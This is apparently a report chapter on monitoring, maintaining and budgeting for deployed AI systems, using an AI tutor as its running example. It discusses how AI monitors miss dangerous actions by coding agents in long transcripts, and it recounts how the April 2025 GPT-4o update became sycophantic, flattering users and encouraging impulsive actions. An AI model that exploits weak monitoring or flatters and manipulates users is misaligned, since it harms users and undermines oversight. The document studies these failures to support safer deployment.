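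AI monitors are particularly weak on very long transcripts. Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested frontier models as monitors of coding agents. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) of harmless activity came first. Tests on short transcripts therefore overstate how well such monitors work on long tasks. In the study, checking a run at several points improved detection. Reminding the monitor what to look for also helped, but not with the subtler cases.

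A monitor may also not be running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not cover conversations on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached a reviewer. Since a log can be empty either because there were no failures or because nothing was being monitored, the tutor's developer could regularly send a harmless test message that should trigger the filter and check that it appears in the log.

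### How users found faults in Claude

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults that its own checks missed. Both concern the quality of Claude's answers, but a safety fault could enter a product in the same ways. The end dates in the table show when Anthropic fixed or reversed each change. A date range means this took longer for some models or services.

| What went wrong | Began | Ended | Days |
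|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September | 30–42 |
| A server setting corrupted some replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| New code sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–17 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
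| New length limits made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the 2025 faults. The first fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

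The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The company ran benchmarks, did spot checks and tried changes on small groups first. The benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

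An average over all users can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose 2% of replies are normally bad, but 20% of replies from the wrong servers are bad. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, Anthropic would need to grade about 150,000 replies from before the change and as many from after it. If it compared the two kinds of server directly, about 45 replies from each would be enough. Developers should therefore record the model version, server type and product with every reply they sample.

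Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters and began work on tools to let engineers investigate complaints without sacrificing privacy.

The 2026 faults were in a different part of the system, the software around the models. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, they affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. As Willison (2026) noted, the models themselves did not cause the problems, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

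In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long periods of reasoning could make the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change.

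The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and internal use. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

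The third change added an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, usually, no more than 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic immediately removed the instruction.

Some users did much of the investigation themselves, though users can correctly notice a problem and still mistake its cause. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported a complaint that an executive at the chipmaker AMD posted on GitHub. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, thanked the executive for the detailed analysis but disputed part of it, saying that one suspected change had only hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen.

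Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the product's standing instructions. Changes that might make Claude less capable will also go through a trial period and a gradual rollout.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check its explanations, but the company had little reason to exaggerate how much its tests missed. In both years, users noticed problems before its tests detected them, even though it had promised better evaluations after the first episode. The tutor's developer should expect the same and make it easy for pupils and teachers to report problems.

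### What incident reports can show

A single report can reveal a harm that nobody had put in the register, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how common the harm is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash. Companies also differ in how much they can find out about crashes involving their vehicles. The reports do not include the distance driven, so a company may look more dangerous just because it has more cars on the road.

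California's reports on self-driving tests include mileage, but companies choose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a company that tests on difficult streets could have a worse record than a competitor with a less capable car.

Suppose a district with 20,000 pupils using the tutor sends in 12 reports of harmful answers, and a district with 2,000 sends in 4. The larger district has three times as many reports but a lower rate, 0.6 per 1,000 pupils compared with 2. Comparing rates may still be misleading if the smaller district has a more visible report button or more watchful teachers. To compare the two fairly, the developer would need to grade a random sample of conversations from each.

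Public databases of AI incidents have similar problems. Each uses its own criteria, and one participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that they rely heavily on news coverage. A dramatic failure is much more likely to be reported than a small loss of learning among thousands of pupils.

The developer can still learn from trends in the reports it receives. It should chart reports per 1,000 active users and mark the date of every product change. A jump on the day of a change is a reason to investigate, though a news story could also have prompted more people to complain.

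### The limits that privacy sets

Privacy rules can stop investigators from seeing the conversations they most need. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not reported. This protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

Removing names from logs does not fully protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research indicating that timestamps and activity details may be enough to identify someone. Summaries of many conversations are safer but less detailed. Companies may also be unable to share logs with outside evaluators because the logs contain personal data or because of promises to business customers.

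The district could give pupils a button that sends a conversation to a reviewer, and have software grade the other conversations so that reviewers see only the passages it flags. Reviewers might then lack the earlier messages that explain a bad answer, so they would need a clear rule for when they may open the whole conversation, for example if a pupil seems to be in danger.

Late harms also make it hard to decide how long to keep data. If the district deletes all logs after 30 days, nobody can examine the autumn's conversations when pupils do badly in June. But keeping everything for a year would leave children's private messages at risk of theft or misuse for longer. As a compromise, the district could keep monthly totals for each pupil, such as the number of full answers requested, and the full text of only a small random sample of conversations, with families' consent.

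### Harms that do not appear in the logs

Even with complete logs, the district could not tell whether pupils can solve equations without the tutor. Logs record what pupils typed, and researchers cannot reliably infer from this what users intended or how a system affected the rest of their lives. To detect these harms, the district needs surveys, tests taken without the tutor, or records from other sources.

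Surveys are useful for effects such as stress or a loss of confidence, but the results depend on who answers. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 5% of pupils feel unable to work without the tutor. If 20% of them answer the survey and only 10% of the other pupils do, the problem will appear to affect 9.5% of pupils. The district would get a better estimate by choosing 300 pupils at random and giving them time in class to answer. It should ask the same questions before launch and at fixed intervals afterwards.

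The district can track learning by linking each pupil's use of the tutor to their school marks, using a code instead of a name. If pupils who often ask for full answers do worse in exams, the tutor may not be the cause, because struggling pupils may ask for more answers in the first place. To estimate the effect of the new version, the district should therefore compare all the pupils who received it with the holdback group, regardless of how much they used it.

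Linked records also include pupils who have stopped using the tutor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pupils become discouraged and average 40% on the monthly quiz, while the others average 65%. The overall average is 62.5%. If the discouraged pupils quit and the developer looks only at active users, the average rises to 65% and the tutor seems to be improving. The district can avoid this mistake by including everyone who started in September and checking their marks again the following year.

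## Setting the budget for monitoring and maintenance

Grading replies, testing pupils without the tutor and keeping an old version running all cost money for as long as people use the tutor. The developer has to decide how often to check for faults and how to divide its budget between finding and fixing them.

### The cost items

The table gives a possible yearly budget. Its prices are illustrative, including the $50 an hour for staff time. The workload comes from the monitoring example, where people check about 55 flagged replies a day.

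| Item | What it pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Storage, access controls and deletion on schedule | $20,000 |
| Grading compute | 50,000 replies a day at $0.002 each | $36,500 |
| Human review | Three minutes for each flagged reply, and a weekly check by teachers that takes 40 hours | $154,000 |
| Long-term studies | Quizzes without the tutor and comparisons with the holdback group | $80,000 |
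| Test upkeep | New questions to replace outdated ones, and regular checks of the grader | $40,000 |
| Repairs | About seven faults a year at $10,000 each | $70,000 |
| Staff on call | Someone who can switch the tutor off at night or at weekends | $60,000 |

The total is about $460,000, and automated grading makes up only 8% of it. Most of the rest is people's time, so a developer that budgets only for computing will fall far short.

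The cost of computing matters more when monitoring agents. If a monitor costs $1 per million tokens, reading a 2,000-token reply costs $0.002, but reading an agent's 800,000-token transcript costs $0.80, or 400 times as much. Participants in the NIST workshops said that long agent tasks particularly strain resources. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", using slightly weaker models or more expensive computation to keep agents' behaviour open to monitoring.

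A developer can save money on human review by paying for most of it only when something seems to have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing first for a shift in the data that a medical AI system receives, and then for a fall in its performance. The first test costs less because it doesn't need correct answers, which are expensive to obtain. But it would miss a change that affects only the answers. If a new syllabus required a different method for long division, pupils would ask an AI tutor the same questions, but its old answers would be wrong. The developer therefore still needs people to grade a small sample of answers regularly.

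### How often to check

Suppose the developer runs a check every T days and each check costs c. Checking then costs c/T a day. Faults arise at an average rate of r a day, and each one costs h a day until a check finds it. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 days and costs hT/2. The average daily cost of checks and faults together is

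c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + rh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh))

For the teachers' check, c is $2,000. If a fault arises once every 50 days, r is 0.02. If each fault makes the tutor less useful to 10,000 pupils, and that loss is worth 50 cents per pupil per day, h is $5,000. The best interval is then √(4,000/100), or about 6.3 days.

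| Days between checks | Daily cost of checks | Daily cost of undetected faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $50 | $2,050 |
| 3 | $667 | $150 | $817 |
| 6.3 | $316 | $316 | $632 |
| 14 | $143 | $700 | $843 |
| 30 | $67 | $1,500 | $1,567 |

Checking weekly costs $636 a day in total, only $4 more than the minimum. An interval half or twice as long as the best one adds just 25% to the total, so the developer can work with rough estimates. If it thinks a fault costs four times as much as it really does, it will check twice as often as it should and pay that extra 25%.

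The formula assumes that a check finds every fault. If each check finds only half of the faults present, a fault lasts 1.5T days on average instead of T/2. The best interval falls to 3.7 days, and the total cost rises to about $1,100 a day. These figures also assume that the next check is just as likely to find a fault that the last one missed. If the test questions never touch the faulty feature, repeating them won't find the fault, and the money is better spent on new questions.

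### Faults that stay hidden at first

For late harms, the bigger problem is usually that a fault has no visible effect for its first L days. Checks during that time cannot find it, but the harm still builds up. The daily cost becomes

c/T + rhT/2 + rhL

The new term does not contain T, so the best interval is still 6.3 days. If L is 60 days, the hidden period costs 0.02 × $5,000 × 60 = $6,000 a day, almost ten times all the other costs combined. Checking every day instead would raise the total from $6,632 to $8,050 a day.

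An earlier signal would help much more. Suppose a short monthly quiz, taken without the tutor's help, reveals a loss of learning after 20 days instead of 60. That would save $4,000 a day, so the quiz would be worth up to about $1.5 million a year. If it caught only half of the faults early, it would be worth half as much. Its value would fall further if it raised false alarms or if quiz scores stopped predicting real learning.

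### Disasters and losses to other people

The formula minimises the average cost, which is a poor guide when one loss could be ruinous or irreversible. Suppose each fault in the tutor's link to pupil records creates a 1 in 10,000 chance per day that someone steals and publishes every pupil's file, at a cost of $50 million. The average loss is again $5,000 a day, so the formula still gives a check every 6.3 days. With about seven faults a year, the annual chance of a theft would be about 1 in 430.

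For such a harm, the developer should first decide what risk is acceptable and then work out the interval between checks. Reducing the risk to 1 in 1,000 a year would require a check every 2.7 days. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would require one every 6.6 hours, which would cost more than $7,000 a day. It would probably be cheaper to limit the damage, for example by letting the tutor read only the file of the pupil using it. If a fault does all its damage at once, finding it later can't reduce the harm, so the damage has to be prevented.

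The developer may also bear only part of the loss. If it would go bankrupt after losing $5 million, it does not bear the remaining $45 million. For the developer, h is then $500 and the cheapest interval is 20 days, which roughly triples the risk of a theft.

The same happens with ordinary faults if pupils and teachers bear 90% of the cost. Moving from 6.3 days to 20 cuts the developer's own daily cost from $348 to $200 but raises the total for everyone from $632 to $1,100. Anyone judging an assurance should therefore ask whose losses the developer included in h.

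### What organisations spend

There is little public evidence on spending. Participants in the NIST workshops said that the costs of comprehensive monitoring are significant and may lead some organisations to avoid monitoring. They also said it was difficult to hire experts and train existing staff. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. None of these comments included cost figures.

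A 2025 survey cited by Williams and Scurrell found that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor accuracy, drift and misuse in the AI systems they use. Among small firms the share was 9%.

Williams and Scurrell took the other 9% figure, for medical AI tools with a surveillance plan, from Dolin and colleagues, who took it from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024). That review covered the public approval summaries of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. A manufacturer may monitor a device without saying so in the summary, so the figure does not show that the other 91% go unmonitored.

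Hospitals have published some of the most concrete costs. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Stanford's health system needed 115 hours to audit two models for fairness and reliability. At $100 an hour, that would cost less than $6,000 per model. But the audit took eight to ten months, so even a hospital with an unlimited budget could not rely on such audits to catch a sudden fault.

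In *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, Wang and Wang (2026) reviewed 12 groups of hospital deployments. In one group, three Taiwanese hospitals spent $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run a tool that drafts nurses' handover notes. The tool saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month, although nurses still had to check and correct the drafts. Wang and Wang did not measure the cost of monitoring. They also did not count the saved hours as money saved, because a hospital's spending falls only if it can use fewer paid hours.

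Most economic studies leave out some of these costs. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which 57% reported operating costs and only 28% reported implementation costs. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* warns that economic models often omit the costs of retraining and monitoring, so they can overstate the financial return. Yet the larger recurring costs usually come after deployment, according to *From surveillance to intelligence*, a review of machine learning for tracking drug-resistant infections. It cites a tool for classifying microbes that lost accuracy over 18 months without retraining.

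Two hospital cases show what the spending can buy. At the American health system UW Health, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Staff who monitored the system noticed the drop, redesigned the template and retrained users. At the University of Pennsylvania, a routine check found that an algorithm for predicting which patients would die had become 7 percentage points less accurate during the pandemic. By then, according to the lead researcher, it had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients.

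AI developers have disclosed some spending on repairs, but mostly for other people's software. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic reported $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits. Neither amount shows what the company spends on monitoring its own models. The credits also pay for computing, although open-source projects are mainly short of people.

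### When repairs fall behind

That shortage is visible in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software with its Claude models. Software companies fix flaws in their own products, but volunteers or nonprofit foundations often maintain open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the open-source flaws at each stage. These were the figures on 2 November:

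| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Human review is the first bottleneck. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without having the outside firms check them, so the maintainers have to do more of the sorting.

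Repair is the second. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) critically reviews Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813 and the number marked fixed grew by 15.

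The figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's higher figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger. By that count, maintainers have fixed 12% of the reported flaws rather than 4%. Anthropic also added 63% of the ledger's entries in the last eight weeks, so many maintainers had little time to respond. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has a commercial interest in the subject. But even by the higher count, about 4,500 reports remain without a fix.

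Poor reports take up time that maintainers need for repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. The ledger also listed 1,670 duplicates in November, up from 2 in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the increase points to a sorting problem at Anthropic. VulnCheck instead took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

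The backlog may do less harm than its size suggests. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Anyone with limited repair capacity should consider the damage each flaw is likely to do as well as the number of flaws.

Companies that control their own code can move faster. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The tutor's developer also controls its own code, but it still needs engineers with time to fix faults. If monitoring finds ten faults a week and the engineers fix six, the backlog grows by more than 200 a year, and better monitoring would only make it longer.

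A repair delay of R days adds rhR to the daily cost, just as a hidden period of L days adds rhL. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait for repairs costs $3,000 a day, nearly five times the cost of checks and undetected faults combined. Each day removed from the average delay saves about $36,500 a year, so an engineer who costs $150,000 a year is worth hiring if they shorten the average delay by at least 4.1 days. Switching off the faulty feature during repairs reduces h and may cost much less than hiring.

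The order of repairs matters too. Suppose one fault costs $5,000 a day and takes ten days to fix, while another costs $1,000 a day and takes one. Fixing the more harmful fault first costs $61,000 in total, but starting with the quick repair reduces this to $56,000. Repairs should start with the fault that has the highest daily cost per day of repair work.

This rule depends on realistic estimates of harm. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nearly every flaw is rated that severely, the ratings do not help anyone decide where to start.

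### Technical debt

Some maintenance work comes from earlier shortcuts. Programmers call this technical debt because a shortcut saves time now but slows later changes, like interest on a loan. In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the idea to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They pointed out that the model is often a small part of a working system, surrounded by software that collects data, connects components and monitors results.

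They warned that changing one part of such a system can affect all the others, because the parts depend on one another in ways that ordinary software tests may not reveal. For example, the tutor's filter may rely on how the old model phrases a refusal. A better model that phrases refusals differently could then make the filter work less well, even though nobody has changed the filter. Other programs may also use the tutor's output without the developers knowing. If the district's reporting software uses the tutor's estimates of pupils' progress, a change to those estimates could put pupils in the wrong support group.

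The paper predates today's chatbots and is based on experience at Google, not on measurements of how much such debt costs. Its categories still help identify work that belongs in the budget. The developer should list every component that depends on the model's behaviour and include the cost of retesting those components in the budget for each update.

The developer can then compare the cost of removing a shortcut with the savings. If cleaning up the tutor's code would cost $30,000 and save $2,000 a month on later changes, the work would pay for itself after 15 months. That is too long if the developer will scrap the whole system within a year, but the shortcut will remain if the developer replaces the model and keeps the surrounding code. The estimate should also include safety, since engineers may need longer to fix an urgent fault in tangled code.

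### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

When one organisation develops a system and another uses it, each may expect the other to pay for monitoring. One participant in the NIST workshops said that customers have no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum", in which monitoring and maintenance of medical AI were fragmented and undervalued. Almost all health systems now review AI tools before launch, according to DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), but it is much less clear who checks them eighteen months later.

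Checking for faults that affect every customer is far cheaper if the developer does it. Suppose 50 districts use the tutor and a fault costs each of them $100 a day, for the same $5,000 total as before. If every district paid for its own $2,000 checks, the best interval for each would be 45 days, and checks and faults would together cost the districts about $4,500 a day. If the developer checked every 6.3 days instead, the total would fall to $632 a day, or about $13 per district. The developer could include each district's share in the price.

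Some faults are local and hard for the developer to see. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers track drift and the system's stability, while the organisations that adopt it check the safety of the system's users or of their own working procedures. For the tutor, the district would pay for quizzes and teachers' reviews, and the developer would pay for grading, test upkeep and repairs. The two would have to agree on how to share data, because the developer cannot connect quiz results to a change in the model without seeing them.

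The contract should state who pays for each item in the budget, how often each check happens and how quickly the developer must fix a serious fault. It should also cover shutting the system down. Wang and Wang describe a hospital chatbot in Southeast Asia that launched in December 2023 and closed in February 2025, after a review prompted by low use and overlap with other systems. Until then, departments updated its content on top of their normal work, and the hospital paid for licences, secure hosting and support. The school district should set aside money to export pupils' work, remove the tutor's access to their records and help teachers move to whatever replaces it.

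## Recognising when short-term measures crowd out safety work

Even when a contract assigns every monitoring task to someone, the work may not get done, because the same people have other targets to meet. At the tutor's developer, approval ratings arrive every day and everyone can see whether a release is on time, but nobody sees the dangerous answers that a well-maintained test prevents. If managers reward what they can see, staff have a reason to take time away from safety work, even if everyone thinks it matters.

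### Dividing effort between measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of this problem. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The model shows that the opponents can be right even when the scores are accurate.

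In the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one it cannot. The employer sees t₁ plus a random error with variance σ², and pays a fixed wage plus a reward of α for each unit it sees. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more of each kind of effort. C is the cost of effort to the worker, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. As long as the worker does some of each task, the best reward is

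α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and it is positive when the two compete for time. The top line is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bottom line grows with the measurement error, so the reward should be weaker when the measure is noisier.

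Suppose an engineer at the tutor's developer can spend time raising pupils' approval, worth $60 an hour to the developer, or keeping the safety tests up to date, worth $120 an hour. The engineer's weekly cost of effort, in dollars, is

C = 5t₁² + 5t₂² + 5t₁t₂ − 150(t₁ + t₂)

The last term is the satisfaction the engineer gets from the work, which is why some of both tasks gets done without a bonus. The engineer keeps working on each task until another hour costs as much as it pays:

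10t₁ + 5t₂ − 150 = α

5t₁ + 10t₂ − 150 = 0

| Bonus per hour of approval work | Hours on approval | Hours on safety tests | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $1,800 |
| $30 | 14 | 8 | $1,800 |
| $60 | 18 | 6 | $1,800 |

The $60 bonus gains the developer nothing, because each extra hour of approval work displaces half an hour of safety work, which is worth twice as much per hour. The engineer also works four more hours a week. If the developer tracks only approval work, the bonus seems to have raised output by 80%. The formula also gives a best bonus of zero (60 − 120 × 5/10 = 0). If safety work were worth only $60 an hour and the measure were perfect, the best bonus would be $30.

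The effect is more extreme when an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the worker's effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would rush, and the homeowner has no good way to measure the builder's care.

Fast-food chains provide some supporting evidence. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit, as the model predicts for people who would not bear the cost of a neglected restaurant. This does not show that a bonus would have led those managers to neglect their restaurants.

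### Managers who borrow from next year

Senior managers also face a visible measure if investors judge the company by its current results. Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that this can lead to short-sighted decisions even when investors fully understand what is happening.

In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by an amount b, for example by cutting back on client service. The company then loses a larger amount, c(b), next year:

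reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

Investors cannot see b, but they know that managers borrow in this way, so they subtract the usual amount. If one manager stopped borrowing, investors would still subtract that amount, and the company would look worse than it was. Every manager therefore keeps borrowing, although nobody is fooled and all the companies would be better off if every manager stopped.

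The manager borrows until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

Here c′(b) is how much the manager will give up next year for an extra dollar of earnings today, and r is now the discount rate. π is the weight the manager gives to today's share price, and a is how strongly current earnings affect investors' forecasts. If r is 10%, π is 0.1 and a is 0.5, the manager will give up $1.83 next year for an extra dollar today. A manager who ignored the share price would give up no more than $1.10.

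The pressure is weaker at companies whose current earnings are a poor guide to their future, such as start-ups with no finished product. With *a* at 0.1, the manager would give up $1.34. An AI developer that is losing money may therefore face little pressure over earnings, but it could face the same pressure over user growth or benchmark scores if investors use those to predict its future.

Stein's model also suggests that spending is most at risk when investors cannot identify it. They can easily identify a new factory in a company's accounts, but they cannot distinguish extra time spent on clients from ordinary running costs. By the same reasoning, a developer under pressure is more likely to cut the hours spent updating old tests than to close a safety team it has announced publicly.

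The economist Michael Jensen disagreed that stock market pressure makes managers short-sighted. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, so managers who care about the price should want to invest. Stein replied that if managers approve only projects with unusually high returns, investors will welcome each announcement even though the managers have rejected many worthwhile projects. Jensen also thought that market pressure stops managers from wasting money. Much of the evidence fits both views, and Stein conceded that ordinary accounting data cannot rule out many important kinds of short-sightedness. Stein's model explains how the problem can arise but doesn't show how common it is.

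### How neglected maintenance creates more work

Cutting maintenance can start a cycle that is hard to stop. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines this cycle in more than a dozen organisations. An organisation's output depends on how many hours people work and on its capability, meaning how much each hour produces. When output falls short of a target, people first work longer hours. When they can't work any more hours, they skip maintenance, training and documentation.

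When people stop doing maintenance, output rises at first because capability takes time to decline. Repenning and Sterman call this the grace period. Later, more things break, and repairs use up the time people would need to resume maintenance. The researchers call this the capability trap.

Suppose the tutor's engineers have 200 hours a week and spend 40 on maintenance, 60 on urgent faults and 100 on new features. To meet a launch date, they stop all maintenance. From the second month, the weekly hours needed for urgent faults rise by 10 each month.

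| Month | Maintenance | Urgent faults | New features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 140 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | 140 | 60 |

The team's weekly feature work falls back to its old level by month 5, but its total since the maintenance cut stays ahead of the old pace until month 9. A manager who reviewed the cut after six months would conclude that it had worked. By month 9, returning to 40 hours of maintenance would leave only 20 hours for features.

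Managers may also learn the wrong lesson from the early gains. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each person and pressures the staff to deliver them. Each person finds two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees a gain of six hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the manager is likely to blame the staff again and apply more pressure.

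Staff under pressure to show short-term progress may hide problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because each concealed known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first. For safety reviewers, this means progress reports are least reliable where the pressure is greatest.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Much of the money went on overtime and rushed orders for parts. A high maintenance budget can therefore be a sign of neglect if most of it pays for emergencies.

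Du Pont then taught staff at some plants how the cycle works and had them do more planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so the ones that joined may already have been better managed.

Recovery usually makes things worse at first. At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. A company that judged the programme by those first six months might have cancelled it.

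All of this evidence comes from case studies, and most of it concerns physical equipment. A similar cycle is plausible for software because, although it does not physically wear out, its tests and filters become outdated as models and users change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of short-term measures hiding a safety problem in an AI product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it tested many small changes separately, then combined them. The final stage of training used several reward signals to rate the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The weights given to these signals shape how the model behaves.

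The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

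This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, in which tasks compete for a worker's time, except that here the signals competed for influence over training. Giving more weight to what users liked in the moment left less weight for the other signals.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
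- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, though some were concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI had also not yet incorporated its research on emotional reliance into the release process. It did test for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

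OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' unease and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

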